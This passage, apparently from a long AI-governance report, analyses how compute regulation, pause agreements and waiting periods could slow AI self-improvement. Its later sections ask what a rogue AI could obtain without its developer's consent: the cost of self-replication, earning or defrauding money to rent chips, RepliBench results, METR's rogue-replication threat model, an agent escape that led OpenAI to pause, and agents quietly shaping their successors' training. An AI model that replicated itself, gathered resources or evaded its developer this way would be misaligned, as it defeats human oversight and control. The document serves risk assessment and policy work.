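The main objection to relying on these holders is that they are themselves racing to automate AI research. In its November filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, Cotra reports. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided the cause is plausibly AI and not extra compute. Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold, but it continued the research. At the end of November it introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days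 Amodei recommends.

Anthropic describes a temptation to continue while others pause, since whoever does so could take the lead. It argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who is ahead but accomplish little else.

One reply to the objection is that few parties have to agree. At the end of 2025, five American developers used about 6 million of the world's 16 million H100 equivalents, and one government has legal authority over all five. An agreement that included China's laboratories would need a second government.

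Another reply is that some leaders of competing AI companies now ask for limits. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

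Whether such calls can lead to restraint depends on what the laboratories really prefer. If each would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and a reliable way to check on one another would be enough for them to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would keep racing even if it knew the others had stopped, so an agreement would also need penalties. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably do so fits an assurance game. But a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make that promise, so what laboratories give up without an agreement is better evidence of their preferences. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only about a tenth of the year or two he hopes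 to gain.

Amodei also thinks restraint can spread without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that demand little of a company, but the chance to take the lead by ignoring a six-week delay is a stronger incentive for a rival than the risk of losing a few recruits.

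The requests may also serve the companies that make them. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the frontier laboratories may sincerely want a slower pace, but that it would also help them strategically by giving them time to deal with problems created by fast model progress. That benefit makes it more believable that they would accept a limit, but it also makes them less likely to propose the right one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower pace, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

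Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination within the industry are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement is easier to reach among a few companies, but antitrust law is meant to prevent dominant companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

### Why regulators would start with compute

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the first full statement of the case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips are easy to withhold and to count (excludable and quantifiable), and a few companies control their supply. Compute is also detectable, because frontier training needs large data centres that draw a lot of power. A government could therefore use compute to find out who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards some uses, and enforce rules by cutting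 off those who break them.

Several tools follow from this, and a few of them already exist.

| Tool | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers tell a government about large training runs | Required in the EU; a similar American order is no longer in force |
| Licensing | A buyer or developer needs permission in advance | Required for many chip exports, but not for training a model in the United States |
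| Customer checks | Cloud companies verify who rents large amounts of compute | Partly covered by the November export rule; a broader American proposal of January 2024 was unfinished when President Biden left office |
| Chip register | An official list records who owns each advanced chip | Proposed |
| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is | Available as optional Nvidia software |

In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose answer returns after 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the key. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress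 introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have some form of location check.

These tools were mostly designed to keep chips away from foreign rivals. A location check can show that a chip is where its owner says it is, but not whether an AI is using it to design a successor. Someone has to look inside the laboratory to find that out. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators such as METR in laboratories with access like an employee's, as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this, but it redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Evaluators may therefore see a great deal that the public and other laboratories do not, and a rival has to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

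### What compute thresholds count

Whether existing laws cover a developer depends mainly on the size of its training runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the model's provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Act's recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic data toward this total.

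None of these laws forbids a larger run. Both American laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 15 minutes. California's law addresses self-improvement indirectly, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally.

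Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. Anthropic's 2026 releases support this warning, because most of them used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has trained a larger model.

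More efficient algorithms make thresholds even less effective. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later, a ninth as many. The figures below show how many operations the same model would need.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
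| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A tenfold yearly gain is plausible if AI speeds up algorithmic progress. If AI doubled the pace, two years of threefold gains would fit into one, for a ninefold gain. Self-improvement would then quickly weaken the thresholds that regulators use to watch for it. The table may exaggerate this erosion, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the advances behind the largest past gains helped less in small training runs.

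Regulators can change the compute threshold, and the Commission can do so without a new law, but they first have to decide what the threshold is for. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced developers, it has to rise as frontier training runs grow. A threshold meant to cover every model that could, say, help to build a biological weapon has to fall as algorithms improve, and would eventually apply to thousands of small developers.

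A threshold for single models also does not cover most of the research behind them. A laboratory with half a million accelerators for research and training, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. That is enough for 6,300 experiments of 10²⁴ operations, each at one hundredth of California's threshold. The laboratory could therefore automate its whole search for better algorithms without any single experiment counting as a frontier training run.

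### Limiting the total instead

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, including experiments as well as final training runs. A company could not get under this limit by using better algorithms to make one run smaller. Better algorithms would still let it achieve more within its allowance, so how much the limit slowed progress would depend on how well research labour can replace compute.

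It is difficult to define which work a limit on AI self-improvement should cover. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that companies cannot escape by renaming their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little compute. They exempt some safety research and product work, although counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and the public keeps access to models.

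Those exemptions are also where a laboratory could most easily hide work on self-improvement. Its agents might use the same chips and the same model to fix bugs for customers in the morning and improve the training code in the afternoon. Researchers might describe a project on making models follow instructions as safety work, though it would also make the models more useful for research. Westover and Sheffield accept that dropping some exemptions would make the rule easier to enforce.

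Enforcing such a limit would require two kinds of evidence. A cloud company's bills can show how many chip-hours a laboratory used, and evaluators embedded in the laboratory can check what it used them for. Both are needed because a laboratory could hide a data centre from its evaluators or, if only the bills were checked, claim that all its computing went to customer service. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Google owns its chips, so there would be no cloud company's bills to check, and someone else would need to count the chips.

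### What the proposals of 2026 would do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls for the option of a slowdown that each participant can verify. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such systems took decades to build and that there is much less time now.

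The waiting period is simpler, since one laboratory can adopt it alone. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It resembles a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, except that researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a laboratory would have to wait about six months after every new frontier model to delay superintelligence by one year. The result depends on one forecasting model, but the reason for it is convincing. The previous model is only slightly worse than the newest one, so a laboratory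 loses little by using it during the wait.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose restricting the models themselves, with shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest measuring models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, the proposal does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

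Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. According to oaoage's summary of his article, loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Laboratories could also change their measured loss by altering their training or the format of the test. Worse, a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

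A common limit would also be hard to apply in practice, because each company now measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall, but not the losses themselves. The companies would need a shared test and would have to keep its text out of their training data. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what a limit on self-improvement should control, but also the hardest to measure. METR, for example, could not rule out a speed-up at Anthropic as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

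The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, is further along. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could eventually provide the verification that a slowdown requires, but the deadlines are for managing risk and don't limit how fast the companies improve their models. The six companies include Nvidia, the largest chip designer, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which own much of the hardware that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

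Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that existing systems already have such traits. A ban that covers products with hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to pass. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. It would have to define how much of the research AI may do, when AI already writes most of the code at several laboratories.

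Amodei wants a federal law too, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should first pause AI research, as soon as possible, then use the pause to show China that it is serious and negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

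They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, America's lead over China might be almost long enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and a lead of months would not be enough for that. Neither has strong evidence for the number of years, but Lifland's plan is safer if the estimate is wrong, provided that China does not use the pause to catch up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause followed by a restart from a worse position would be a blunder. He expects governments to try to slow AI at some point anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

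### The power to stop and the power to direct

Anyone with enough control to stop self-improvement everywhere might use it to stop everyone else's while continuing their own. Altman told OpenAI employees about three possible endgames for AI, including one in which a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Officials could do something similar by refusing chips or training licences to all projects except their own.

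*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people who controlled the best AI systems could use them to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could be loyal to one leader. They could also have secret loyalties and pass them on to the next generation of systems, which they help to train. And if only a few people had access to the best systems, they could plan cyberattacks, design weapons or develop political strategy with abilities that nobody else could match.

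Self-improvement makes exclusive access more valuable. If one project doubled its pace while regulators held all others at the old pace, it would gain a year's lead for every year of work. Its leaders would also need fewer human researchers, who might otherwise have noticed what was happening and told someone. OpenAI's statement lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition, and merging or licensing laboratories until only one remains would lose that benefit.

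Some limits carry less of this risk. A cap that applies to every laboratory, including the government's, gives nobody a lead, while a licence that an official can grant or refuse invites favouritism. A waiting period on internal use holds back the leader and lets the others catch up. A pause on public releases can leave outsiders further behind if the company keeps using its unreleased models. Anthropic has adopted both measures, but its wait before internal use is 14 days, which is too short to stop it from using new models internally while the public waits.

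It also helps to divide control among holders with different interests. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could each stop the supply of new chips, but neither has a frontier laboratory that would profit from the shortage. Evaluators can report that a company is secretly racing, but they don't control its chips. When many holders have a veto, it is easier to start a slowdown and harder for a private takeover to succeed. However, any one holder can also block useful work for selfish reasons, and separate vetoes give no protection if a single government can pressure all the other holders into refusing together.

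## What an AI system could obtain without its developer's consent

Most of the limits proposed in 2026 apply to developers, which order chips openly and can account for how they use them. An AI system that tried to improve itself without its developer's consent would do neither. It would have to get resources elsewhere or divert its developer's. Premise 4, that an AI system could not get the inputs another way, is more convincing for outside resources than for the developer's own data centres. How convincing it is also depends on what the system is trying to do.

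### Copying, running and improving

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers inside its network), its code and the software it runs in. Making a replica takes no new data and almost no compute. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. Developers of open models let anyone download the weights, so obtaining them doesn't require theft.

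Running the copy costs money. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two eight-GPU servers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November, so the two servers would cost $47 an hour, or about $410,000 a year, though they could run many agents at once. Smaller models cost far less to run.

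*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an agent copying itself and running the copies, which creates a self-sustaining population that outlives the agent's original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. Such a population can do more work than one agent, including more research, but each copy is only as capable as the original. Developing a more capable successor requires training, and usually experiments to find out how to train it.

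### What a successor would cost

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable frontier example, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. An H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s for three months. At $2 a chip-hour, the price in the earlier examples, it costs about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour is now a little low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The research firm's index of H100 rents, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, stands at $2.82, close to the EconoTimes figure. At $2.95, the run costs $205 million. The index was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when the same run would have cost $460 million.

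Further training of an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which 24 H100s could finish in under 18 hours.

| What the system trains | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing model, on a billion more tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 417 | $830 | $1,230 |
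| A frontier model, with methods ten times as efficient | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| A frontier model | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | $205 million |
| A frontier model, including experiments | 10²⁷ | 690 million | $1.4 billion | $2 billion |

The last row assumes that the final run takes a tenth of all research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. If the share were 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the total at $2.95 would be about $900 million. A system could save most of this by using published methods and skipping the experiments. But if its developer had trained it with better, unpublished methods, the successor might be worse than the system.

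Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill, or bring it closer in ability to a stronger model whose answers it trains on. There is little evidence that a series of such small runs could make a model more capable than the best existing ones.

### What it could earn

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to pay its own way. Its expected revenue, E[R], has to cover its operating costs:

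E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries,

where C_retries is the cost of failed attempts. If revenue is lower, the agent stops running once its money is gone. If revenue is higher, the agent can pay for more copies. A surplus of 10% a week, all reinvested, would double the number of copies in just over seven weeks, until they ran short of customers or chips.

The earnings on record are tiny. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also report that a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. The blog would therefore barely have covered the cost of running one cheap agent. Even if the agent saved the full $200 every week, it would need nearly 20,000 years to pay for the $205 million run.

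In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, the best agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they could earn now. If each copy of a system made a profit of $10 an hour, 24 hours a day, about 2,300 copies could pay for the frontier training run in a year.

Competition would make such a profit hard to keep, because customers can usually hire an equally good model from a legitimate company. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that prices for AI tokens and GPU rentals moved in opposite directions this year. Tokens got cheaper, and GPU rentals got more expensive. A system that sold its work and rented its chips would therefore earn less per token and pay more per chip, unless it also learned to get more work out of each chip, as the legitimate companies presumably have.

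### METR's threat model

Fraud could bring in much more. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024, reproduced in part by Longterm Wiki) estimates that rogue AI agents, meaning those that no person or human organisation controls, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market in business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. METR had expected rogue agents to struggle to earn enough money to expand, and to get many chips without legal legitimacy. It concluded that neither problem was a decisive barrier, and that the agents could multiply until they did the work of thousands or even millions of people.

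That would pay for a frontier training run at today's rental prices, but METR chose 5% as an illustration, not a forecast. The agents would have to compete with experienced criminals, and banks and police forces in several countries would be looking for a new group stealing on that scale. The agents would also have to rent 32,000 H100s for three months, or fewer for longer, and cloud companies check large customers more carefully than small ones.

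According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents with only the minimum abilities would reach a dangerous scale, meaning more than 10,000 H100 equivalents. Renting 10,000 for a year costs about $260 million at $2.95 an hour each. These chips would take nine and a half months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and during that time the agents would have none left for experiments or for earning money.

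Ten thousand H100s are also only 0.6% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A rogue AI population running on that many chips could do serious harm in other ways, but it would fall further behind the laboratories every month as long as they kept developing AI. If the laboratories agreed to a long pause, it could start to catch up. A slowdown lasting years would therefore need a way to find large groups of chips outside the agreement, whether people or AI systems were using them.

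### RepliBench

METR's argument is mostly about whether the money and chips exist, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models have the skills to get them. Its RepliBench has 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping access to it. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying compute from a cloud provider.

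The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and compute. They did worse at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it.

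A real attempt has to get through all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would complete all four 66% of the time. The chance of complete success can therefore rise much faster than scores on single tasks. A system that could try repeatedly would need to succeed only once, though a failed attempt might alert its developer.

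In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to be able to replicate themselves under real conditions, and it had no evidence that any model had tried to do so spontaneously. These findings are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at long tasks. Today's models would probably score higher, so the 2025 scores are not good evidence that models still can't replicate themselves.

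*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven newer models in cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions outside the scope of the task. The tests did not measure replication, and the institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive, but the results make it harder to assume that models will stay within what people have authorised.

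METR has given a separate threshold for rogue replication a lower priority than tests of general autonomy, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary. This seems sensible, because a model that could carry out long projects without help would probably have most of the skills that replication requires. But it leaves few direct measurements of how close current models are to being able to replicate.

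### Inside the laboratory

The resources that are scarce outside an AI laboratory are already present inside it. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. One per cent of that half would take eleven months, or a little over a month if the run were ten times as efficient.

A laboratory also has expert data, unpublished research code and the results of past experiments. An outside system would have to do without these or repeat much of the work. The cost of repeating it accounts for most of the difference between $205 million and $2 billion in the table.

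*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents doing AI research might create an unauthorised deployment inside the company, and that dangerous capabilities could then grow out of control on the developer's own servers. METR has since looked for this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. This is a cautious claim, and a minimal deployment is much less than a training run, but the claim is about systems that already exist. A rogue population that buys its own chips is still hypothetical.

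A shortage of chips on the outside market gives almost no protection against an AI system taking compute without consent, because a rise in the rent of an H100 from $2 to $3 an hour doesn't affect a system that isn't paying. A shortage inside the laboratory may help a little, because research teams competing for chips would soon notice if many were missing. Beyond that, protection depends on how well the developer knows what its chips are being used for. OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped, is evidence that a developer can detect such an event and respond, but not that it detects all of them.

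An agent might not need extra chips to influence its successor. Agents already write much of the code that laboratories use to train new models, so one could do this during a training run that the developer had approved and paid for. Limits on compute, data or money would not prevent it, because the agent would use only what people had given it for that run. The developer would have to check the agent's work.

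### What scarcity prevents and what it only delays

Premise 4 is strongest for a system outside any laboratory that depends on lawful income and does its own research. Such a system would need about $2 billion to reach the frontier, and no known agent has earned even 0.001 per cent of that. Scarcity also makes a single frontier training run with published methods unlikely, but large-scale fraud could pay for one, probably after a delay of a year or more. Scarcity hardly slows fine-tuning or rewriting the software around a model, because a modest income would cover either. The premise fails inside a laboratory for any system that can use the developer's chips unnoticed.

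| What the system tries to do | Outside a laboratory | Inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune itself or rewrite its agent code | Scarcity hardly slows it | Scarcity hardly slows it |
| Train a frontier model with known methods | Scarcity delays it, perhaps for years | Depends on whether the developer notices |
| Run a full research programme | Scarcity rules it out for now | Depends on whether the developer notices |

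Cheaper training would weaken the premise. If efficiency triples every year and rental prices stay the same, the $205 million run will cost about $23 million in two years and under $8 million in three. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier by then, but it would be as capable as one trained that way today and therefore about as dangerous in the wrong hands. Costs could fall more slowly for a system with few chips, because some of the largest past efficiency gains helped less in small runs.

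More rentable chips would weaken it too. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, so even a new customer with plenty of money could not have rented any on demand. That may be changing, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. If the fall in AI shares forces more companies to cut back, chips could become cheaper and easier to find, just when laboratories have less money to buy them.

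Human accomplices could make the largest difference. A person with a company and a good reputation can sign contracts that an AI system cannot, and a rich one could pay for the training run. Accomplices might act for profit, out of conviction, or without knowing whom they were working for. A government or rival laboratory with its own data centres could provide nearly everything the system lacked outside its developer's systems. The system would then be improving itself with the consent of that new developer, but not of the one that built it.
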